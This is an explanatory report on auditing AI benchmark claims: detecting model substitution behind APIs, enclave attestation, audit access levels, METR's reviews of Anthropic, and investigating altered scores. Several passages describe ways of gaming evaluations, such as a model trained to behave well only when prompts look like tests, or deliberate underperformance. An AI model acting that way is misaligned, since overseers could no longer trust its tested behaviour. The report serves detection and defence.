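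Simple checks of which model is answering don't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models who had made them, and found that a one-line system prompt could often make them name the wrong company. Comparing answers word for word failed too. The researchers turned off the randomness in two models and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, but the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

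#### Comparing samples of answers

A statistical test allows for such differences by comparing many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether answers from two interfaces differ more from each other than answers from the same interface do. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test's power, or chance of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77% across a range of modified models. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

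Staff may submit a specially tuned checkpoint, so the most relevant result for an audit of staff concerns fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through the data, they could tell the tuned model from the original more than half the time.

Mixing in genuine answers weakens the test. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of a large model's answers with those of a copy that stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the test did no better than chance.

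#### A cheap test with five questions

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use very simple questions, such as asking the model to pick a number, letter or colour. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices acts as a fingerprint. The auditor asks five questions 1,000 times each on the trusted interface and 50 times each on the suspect one. A chi-squared test then gives a p-value for each question, and the method combines the five:

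T = the average of tan[π(0.5 − p)]

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If the p-values are 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value is 0.005, so one question that clearly separates the two models is enough, even when the other four don't.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 recent models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, with each model posing as each of the others. For each of the four claimed models they examined in more detail, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. This average covers 15 impostors for every honest interface, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, though the method aims for 5%. The method is cheap, at $0.003 to $0.048 per check plus up to $0.96 to build the fingerprint.

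Changing the settings can trigger an alarm even if the model is the same, and for some models a minor change is enough. The auditor therefore has to match the settings of the two interfaces as closely as possible. This sensitivity is also useful, because the auditor is looking for changes such as a hidden sentence in the system prompt. An alarm can't show whether the prompt, the model or an added tool caused it, so the auditor should then ask for the configuration.

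The five questions are also easy to recognise. A developer could answer them with the real model and everything else with the substitute.

#### Tests that need a copy of the model

An auditor who can run a trusted copy of the model can check the interface with ordinary-looking prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the interface once and to their own copy many times. They score all the answers by how predictable the words are to the copy, then find where the interface's answer ranks among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so answers that keep ranking near one end show that the interface is running something different from the copy.

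Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address the problem that honest companies run the same model with different settings. For each answer, they calculate

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise measures how improbable the words are under the claimed model. A different randomness setting shifts z for all the answers together, so the method first finds the setting that brings the total closest to zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. The researchers set the alarm threshold by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, more than 5 such answers in 200 raise the alarm.

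The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest commercial interfaces. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests, with thresholds set on the same honest configurations, had no power against 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues ran that comparison to promote their own method, but the result is plausible because a threshold loose enough to accept every honest configuration can be too loose to catch a few bad answers.

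The method almost never detected substitution in long answers, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform. This case matters most for staff tampering, because staff who want to deceive an auditor would probably also use a close relative of the real model. However, they might use it for the whole audit, which should be easier to detect than the substitution rates of up to 25% that the researchers tried.

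Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two words tie as the model's most likely next word. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, so these prompts are a sensitive test for changes. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones, so an auditor could run it every hour to check that nobody swaps the model during an audit.

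A developer can defeat all of these tests if it recognises the audit's test items and uses the substitute only for those. After the audit, the auditor should therefore send a sample of the items through the customer account and check whether the answers match the ones the developer supplied. This reveals little to the developer, which has already seen the items.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

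If the developer cooperates, the auditor doesn't have to infer the model's identity from its answers. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs code its owner can't alter or read. It can sign an attestation, which is a statement of exactly which code, model and data produced an output. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

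1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. It creates an encryption key and signs a statement of which software it is running.
2. The developer checks this statement and sends in the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test code and items. Neither side sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test in an isolated area and calculates one overall result.
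4. The enclave signs an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the items, and publishes it in a public log.
5. When a customer uses the product, an enclave loads the model and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, it stops. Otherwise it signs each answer, so the customer can verify that the answer came from the tested model.

Without the last step, customers couldn't tell whether they were getting the tested model.

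#### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on three tests with 500 prompts each. They compressed the model because their enclave had little memory and could use only an ordinary processor.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
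| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost ($2.61) to the graphics processor's ($0.12).

Speed is a bigger obstacle, because a coding test that uses 30 million tokens would take this enclave more than six months. The enclave's attestation would also certify the compressed model's score, which is 7.5 points lower than the uncompressed model's score on the graphics processor. In an optional step of the protocol, the enclave compresses the model and signs a record linking the two versions, but their scores would still differ.

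#### Enclaves on graphics processors

Newer graphics processors have removed most of this slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a similar small model on an Nvidia H100 with its enclave features switched on. The processor produced 15% fewer tokens per second when it handled one request at a time, but only 3% fewer with 64 requests at once.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested much larger models on a machine with eight of the newer B200 graphics processors. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four processors and about 3% on eight. The loss reached 30% to 40% with badly configured software or with long inputs and short answers. One cause was the encrypted channel from the main processor to the graphics processor, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. Sending all the instructions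 for a step together removes nearly all of that delay.

On these figures, running a large test in an enclave is practical, but Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company. They measured speed without testing whether the enclave was secure, and they left out start-up and attestation time. They also used a single machine, so their results don't cover models spread across several.

An auditor may also have to work with graphics processors without enclave features. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which an enclave on the main processor checks results from an untrusted graphics processor before using them. The system covers attention, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones, and doesn't try to keep the model or the questions secret.

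#### Whom the auditor still has to trust

With an enclave, the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip instead of the developer. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, and a developer that owns the machine has plenty of time to tamper with it unobserved. Running the audit at a cloud company that neither side controls is safer. Repeating the test on enclaves from different makers also makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the test items.

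Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government. This is a less serious objection to using enclaves in a commercial audit, because an ordinary company's staff are a weaker opponent. To defend against governments, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors the chip. The case would erase the signing keys if anyone tried to open it. As of April 2025, the proposal still needed substantial research.

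### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first commits to its model, much as it would by publishing a hash. It then generates a mathematical proof that this exact model produced a given answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or rerunning it.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers the amount prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and expects it to remain so for some time. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Neither work measures the computation needed for a large model.

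| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Extra cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | The chip's maker | 2.2 times the cost without an enclave | Prototype for small models |
| Enclave on graphics processors | The chips' makers | 1% to 3% of speed if well configured | Works for large models on one machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Orders of magnitude | Research on selected smaller models |

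An auditor who needs proof of a large model's identity today should ask for an enclave on graphics processors.

### What an attestation can't show

An attestation can't show that the test was any good. If a questionnaire doesn't predict behaviour, running it in an enclave makes the score authentic but no more predictive. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about agreements between countries, where the weak science of testing could remain a problem even after engineers solve the security problems.

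An attestation of a test also cannot show how the developer trained the model, because a hash only identifies the file. A model that has memorised the test items will still get a valid attestation. Petrie and colleagues think their monitored chips might one day be used to verify that nobody had trained a model to do badly on purpose, but that this would be very hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

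The attestation also covers only what the enclave measures. If the hashes leave out the system prompt, staff can add a sentence to it that makes the model look better and still get a valid signature. Bicakci includes the prompt template and the scoring rules in the signed record, and an auditor of AI tests should do the same for the system prompt, the effort setting and the number of attempts.

A valid attestation doesn't prove that the test was run only once. Schnabl and colleagues assume that nobody blocks the enclave's connections, but a developer that controls the network could cut the connection whenever a result looked bad and start again. To prevent this, the enclave should record the start of each run in a hash-chained log outside the developer's control before it loads any test items.

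An attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory had the same software as the cars on the road. A developer could similarly train one model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, and its hash would match everywhere. To catch that, the auditor has to measure behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. For flattery, the auditor could hide the test questions in long, realistic conversations on a customer account and compare how often the model gives in with the rate in the official test.

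## Hiring an outside auditor and knowing what the audit can rule out

An auditor needs the company's permission to compare hashes, read run logs or interview testers. An outside auditor gets it through a contract, whose terms largely determine whether the auditor could catch an employee who altered a score.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The levels are meant for auditing safety and security, but they also differ in how well an auditor could detect altered test results. The costs are rough estimates, and the readiness column gives their forecast from January 2026.

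| Level | What the auditor gets | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness | Could the auditor catch altered results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several versions of the model, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already | Rarely, because the auditor largely takes the company's word |
| 2, moderate | Deeper access to the main models, samples of test logs and computing records, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Yes, if staff cherry-picked results in an area the auditor sampled |
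| 3, high | Full access to all models, detailed logs and training data, and the right to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Usually, unless several people collude or someone has tampered with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs on all systems, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Yes, since the design assumes active deception |

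A level 1 auditor would probably miss the tester who logged only the best 12 of 40 runs, which made the published average 2.8 points too high. The company's documents list 12 runs, and a 2.8-point gap in a re-run could easily be mistaken for chance. A level 2 auditor could find from the computing records that testing the checkpoint used enough computing for 40 runs, but only if the auditor's sample includes that checkpoint and the weeks when the runs took place. A level 3 auditor sees the company's full computing accounts, so the tester would need help to hide the other 28 runs. Level 4 auditors assume that someone may have helped, so they examine the hardware for tampering and have specialists try to defeat the auditors' own checks.

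The levels are meant for cases where the company itself might deceive the auditor. Managers who suspect one of their own employees can get a good answer for much less money, because they can hand over the complete log and computing records for a single test, and the auditor can more safely assume that the company is honest. The computing for a re-run can be inexpensive too, as ARC Prize's two best-known runs of Astra showed.

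A narrow audit can still mislead people if they apply its result too widely. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many checkpoints, internal tools and custom versions, so an auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about one model. An auditor who received only the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick could have truthfully confirmed that Arena's voters liked it, but customers would have learned nothing from this about the version they could download.

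Readers should therefore look closely at how an auditor words the conclusion. At level 1, a typical conclusion is that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of some ability. At level 2, the auditor might report having repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The second conclusion is much stronger, but it still applies only to the tests the auditor repeated.

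### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public example of an audit with deep access comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November 2026, it published two reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and the speed of the company's research. METR did not accuse anyone at Anthropic of altering a test result.

The main one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A newsletter post by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received:

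| Anthropic gave METR | Anthropic held back |
|---|---|
| Test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks | Some information it considered too sensitive |
| Figures on training, computing and efficiency | Particularly sensitive topics, which the interviews excluded |
| Staff surveys, code counts and internal analyses | |
| About 15 interviews with key staff | |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with significant uncertainty.

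As part of the same work, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the risk report Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### A public and a private version

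METR could compare the public risk report with a private version. The public version described the research speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

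Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, so nobody had to change a number to give the public a more reassuring impression. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. An auditor who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong. METR could see what the public wording left out because it had both versions, and KSL reports its view that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

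An auditor should ask for earlier drafts of an announcement as well as the test logs. Anthropic has shared drafts before, providing both redacted and unredacted ones for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

#### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

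Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

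His explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would interest competitors. But outsiders can't tell whether every redaction fits it. They know METR's conclusions, and can be fairly sure that Anthropic didn't dictate them, since some were unwelcome, but they can't follow all the reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers who have seen less than METR can't judge whether it settled on the right view.

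Redactions do not always remove this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states at the top that no redacted information was important to the conclusions unless the text notes it. Every published audit should include a one-sentence statement like this, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust.

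METR's estimate also relied on data from Anthropic. If an employee had altered the scores of the unreleased models, the figure of 1.9 would be wrong too, and outsiders cannot re-run tests on models they don't have. Nothing suggests that this happened. METR set out to measure acceleration, whereas an audit for altered scores would have had to check those scores first.

#### The level these audits reached

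The acceleration assessment came close to level 2 in access and duration, but it covered a single subject. A full level 2 audit would also require the auditor to repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the tested models were the ones in use.

In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that goes further in some ways. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, whereas a level 3 auditor could examine any system. Level 3 also calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Nobody appears to have reached level 3 or 4 yet.

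Even a careful review can fail if the developer tries to game it. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand such an attempt.

### What to settle before the audit starts

#### Who chooses the auditor and the tests

Outside experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company that does this can act quickly and pick someone it trusts with its secrets, but it can also pick someone friendly. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A board committee, rather than the executives who want to publish the score, could also choose the auditor.

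To check whether staff altered results, an auditor has to repeat the company's own tests, because a different test might give a different score even if nobody altered the original. But the auditor should choose which results to repeat, because if the company chooses, staff could select only results they hadn't altered.

An auditor's own tests are more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. The company should not be able to watch these tests, since its staff could then train the next model on them.

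#### Who pays

The audited company usually pays, which is simple and puts the cost on the business that benefits from the audit, but the auditor may hope for another contract. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have several sources of income and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR says it is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But developers give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

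METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later in the year. This one case doesn't show that criticism is always safe, but it is better evidence of independence than a policy document.

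Donors are unlikely to pay for an audit of an ordinary company's customer service chatbot. A large customer could instead pay for it and receive the report directly, or several customers could share the cost.

#### Access to logs and staff

A company has good reasons to limit an auditor's access. Logs can contain customer data, and an employee may reveal a secret unrelated to the test during an interview. The two sides can agree on topics beforehand, as METR and Anthropic did. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews. A tester is more likely to mention a missing run if the manager who wanted it removed is not present.

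The contract should list the records the auditor will receive, such as the run log, raw answers, system prompts and each account's computing use, and specify what happens if the company withholds any of them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as they would under financial auditing standards. They also recommend a fair way to settle disputes.

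#### The right to publish

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this tier. At the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their report, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. At the third, METR has similar rights and much deeper access. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review.

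The right to approve what an auditor publishes protects a company's secrets and may persuade a cautious company to allow an audit. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Giving companies the right to approve audit reports before publication can mislead the public in the same way as reporting only the best of many test runs. If ten companies commission audits and the four that get bad reports refuse to publish them, readers see only six favourable reports, even if every auditor did honest work. A good compromise is to let the company correct factual errors before publication but give it no say over the conclusions. The company should also announce the audit before it starts, so that people notice if no report appears.

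#### Who decides on redactions

Anthropic's two arrangements with METR show the main options for redaction. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. For the METR team now working inside the company, it can redact only narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The second arrangement is better for readers, but the company has to predict which secrets an auditor might come across.

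UA.News also reports that Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison favours Anthropic, because bank inspectors have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

An audit of a test score needs few redactions. The company can reasonably remove secret test items, but the public report should always give the published score, the re-run score, the number of runs and whether the hashes matched. The board should get the full version, and Brundage and colleagues would in some cases also send it to a regulator.

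### The case for limited access

The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers should give outside assessors only the information they need. Training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are valuable intellectual property, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The forum wants assessors to prove, before they receive such material, that they can protect it.

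METR's own experience shows that this concern is real. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

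Developers are not always more secure than auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. They suggest that auditors use monitored company laptops or work in the company's offices, so that the most sensitive material stays within the company. Anthropic has provided both laptops and office access to its METR team.

Audits also take time. The forum says that repeating all of a company's tests needs a lot of computing and staff attention, and that assessors may not be able to reproduce the original conditions exactly. By the time a long audit ends, the company may have released another model. Brundage and colleagues agree that findings can go out of date within days or weeks. They would automate checks of things that change quickly, such as configurations, and review things that change slowly, such as who approves a release,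 once or twice a year. An auditor can also check the logs behind a score after launch, without delaying the release.

The forum's other objection is that few people have both the testing skills and the specialist knowledge for this work, and that assessors' methods vary in quality. Internal teams know their own systems better. This objection is strong for tests of dangerous biological or hacking abilities, where a weak outside team could easily miss something. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part. An audit for altered scores requires expertise that is easier to find, because a competent engineer who knows some statistics can count runs, compare hashes and re-mark saved answers.

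Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR but was giving her personal views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists could then form their own views and see which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

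Her first point applies much less to test scores, because a claim such as "This checkpoint solved 61% of these 400 items in this configuration" is precise enough to verify. The trade-secret argument is also weaker. METR needed some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets to work out how fast Anthropic's research was going, but someone checking a score can usually manage with the log, the answers and a way to run the model. The main exception is when staff are suspected of training the model on the test, since checking that may require a search of the training data.

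### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them for serious risks, but does not require an outsider to do it. Companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff, unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

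California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027 and does not require an outside audit either.

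Compliance with US federal policy is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order calls for a framework in which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Separately, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

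These rules and pledges mainly concern severe risks. None requires a developer to let an outsider check a coding score in a launch announcement or a claim that a chatbot flatters its users less. A customer who wants to check either has to negotiate the right to an audit before signing the contract.

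## Investigating a suspected alteration

The first sign of an altered result may be a low score when the test is re-run, a log with more runs than were announced, or a remark from a colleague. The organisation doesn't yet know whether anyone did anything wrong, and a person who did can often still delete the evidence.

The American rules on research misconduct offer a good procedure for AI companies to copy. The Office of Research Integrity divides the work into three stages. In an assessment, an official decides whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to pursue. In an inquiry, which normally takes no more than 90 days, investigators gather preliminary facts. Only the third stage, a full investigation, can end in a finding of misconduct. For a single test score, a company could finish the first two stages in a few days, but it should still keep the stages separate so that nobody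 decides who is guilty based on one disappointing re-run.

### Evidence, investigators and interviews

The company should copy the records before it tells anyone on the testing team. The Office of Research Integrity requires institutions to secure the evidence, whenever possible, before or when they notify the accused. For a test score, that means the run log, raw answers, checkpoint, harness, grader, system prompt, computing records, drafts of the announcement and messages between staff. Checkpoints are the most urgent to copy because they take up a lot of storage and a company may delete old ones automatically.

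Someone in the security department can suspend automatic deletion for the whole research division, to avoid revealing which result is under suspicion. That person then copies the relevant files to a place the testers can't reach and records a hash of each file, so that the investigators can later prove they changed nothing.

Investigators should not report to anyone who ran the test, approved the score or needed it to be high. The federal rules exclude people with unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest. They also forbid the official who runs the process from making the final decision. In an AI company, an internal auditor could lead the investigation with help from an engineer on an unrelated team, and a committee of the board could decide. In a start-up where everyone owns shares, the company probably needs an outsider. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*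 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California has passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which may make suitable people easier to find.

The investigators then list every innocent explanation they can think of, including a different effort setting, a new grader, an updated model, chance, cheating by the model and a typing mistake in the announcement. They test these one at a time. They make the list first because people who already suspect a colleague may stop looking once they find evidence that fits their suspicion.

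Investigators should review the records before interviewing anyone, so that they can check what people tell them. They should interview each person separately and ask how the team chose the score before showing anyone the list of runs. They also need to talk to whoever wrote the announcement, who may have received only one score and not known about the others. The accused should get the allegation in writing and supervised access to the evidence, so that an honest tester can point out, for example, that a broken tool spoiled most of the runs.

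### An invented case

A company announces that its new model scored 78% on a 200-item coding test. The announcement doesn't mention the reasoning effort, the version of the grader or the number of runs. Two months later, the company's internal auditor repeats the test ten times with the current settings and gets an average of 71%. After securing the records, the investigators restore the original conditions:

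| Step | Average score | Gap from 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten re-runs with current settings | 71% | 7 points |
| Ten re-runs with the original reasoning effort | 74% | 4 points |
| The same answers as in the second row, marked by the original grader | 75% | 3 points |

The first two causes involved no wrongdoing. The product team lowered the default effort after the launch to save money, and a newer version of the grader marks about two more answers wrong. The announcement should have stated the effort setting and the grader version, but neither made the score false.

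That leaves 3 points. Single runs of this test typically vary by about 2 points, so an honestly reported run would score at least 3 points above the average about 7% of the time. The re-runs alone therefore can't show whether the reported score came from a lucky run or was picked from several runs because it was high.

The log records nine complete runs over two days, all on the released checkpoint and in the same configuration. They scored 72%, 73%, 73.5%, 74.5%, 75%, 75.5%, 76.5%, 77% and 78%. Their average is 75%, the same as in the re-runs. The highest of nine scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true score, or 3 points here, so picking the best run is enough to explain the rest of the gap.

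This is undisclosed selection, not fabrication, because the model did solve 156 of the 200 items in one run. The saved answers still earn 156 marks from the original grader, and the computing records show that the run took place. Leaving out the other eight scores misled readers.

Because the federal definition of falsification includes omitting results, a tester who knowingly hid the eight lower scores might still have falsified the result. Further evidence could also change the finding:

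| Further evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The announcement says that 78% came from a single run or is an average | Alteration, because the published description is false |
| The best run secretly allowed extra attempts | Alteration |
| The 78% run has no saved answers, computing use or access to the test items, while the other eight have all three | Probably fabrication |
| The testers had recorded a fault in the other eight runs before seeing any scores | No improper selection, though the announcement should have mentioned the excluded runs |
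| The testers sent all nine scores and the average, and the writer copied the wrong figure | Error |
| A manager told the testers not to mention the other runs | Still selection, but deliberate |

### How strong the evidence has to be

In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed three requirements for a finding of research misconduct. The act must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, meaning with indifference to a known risk. The evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The institution must prove its case and consider credible evidence of honest error.

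The first requirement could be hard to meet in AI, because testers can argue that companies often publish their best score. That defence would be weak if the company's own test plan called for the average of all runs, and stronger if there was no plan.

The federal rules apply the same standard of evidence to falsification and fabrication. A company that may dismiss someone could reasonably ask for more in the worst cases:

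| Finding | What investigators have to show | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The score is wrong and an honest mistake explains it | More likely than not |
| Selection | Staff had other valid results and left them out because of their scores | More likely than not, normally from the log |
| Alteration | Someone changed part of the test and knew, or ignored a clear risk, that the published description was false | More likely than not, with support from two independent records |
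| Fabrication | No run produced the score, and the person who reported it knew this | Clear and convincing, meaning much more likely than not |

Stricter standards of proof will let some guilty people keep their jobs. But the company can still withdraw a score it knows is wrong, even if it never finds out who was responsible.

Under the federal rules, destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution shows that the accused did it knowingly after learning of the allegation. It also counts as evidence if the accused claims to have records but refuses to hand them over. A company that never told its testers to save their answers can't treat missing answers as evidence against them.

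### The harm of a false accusation

A statistically significant gap between a published result and a re-run doesn't by itself make misconduct more likely than not. Suppose staff have altered 5 of 100 published results, and a re-run flags 80% of the altered results and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 4 altered results and about 5 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged results will be honest.

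An accusation can damage a tester's reputation at other companies, since few companies do this work and their staff often know one another. It also harms the company's testing. Colleagues who see someone punished for an odd score have a reason to keep quiet about their own failed runs, and the faulty grader or wrong setting that caused the score stays in use.

The Office of Research Integrity allows only people who need to know to learn the names of those involved until there is a final finding of misconduct. If the institution clears someone, it must make reasonable efforts, on request, to restore that person's reputation. The institution can still warn that published data may be unreliable while keeping names confidential. The company in the invented case could therefore add a note on the first day saying that it is rechecking the 78%, without suggesting that anyone cheated.

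### What a correction should contain

For the invented case, the company could publish this notice beside the original announcement:

| Part of the notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old score | 78% |
| New score | 75% |
| What changed | The old score was the highest of nine runs. The new one is the average of all nine, which ranged from 72% to 78%. |
| Settings | High reasoning effort and version 1.4 of the grader for both scores |
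| Current product | 71% with the present default effort and version 1.5 of the grader |
| Dates | Old score published on 3 March; corrected on 21 May |
| Approval | The head of testing approved the old score, and the board's audit committee approved the correction |

The old score has to stay visible so that customers can judge whether it affected their decision to buy. They can use the dates to work out which documents may have repeated it. Naming the roles of the people who approved each score shows whether someone has corrected their own work. The organisation doesn't need to name the tester or speculate about motives in the notice.

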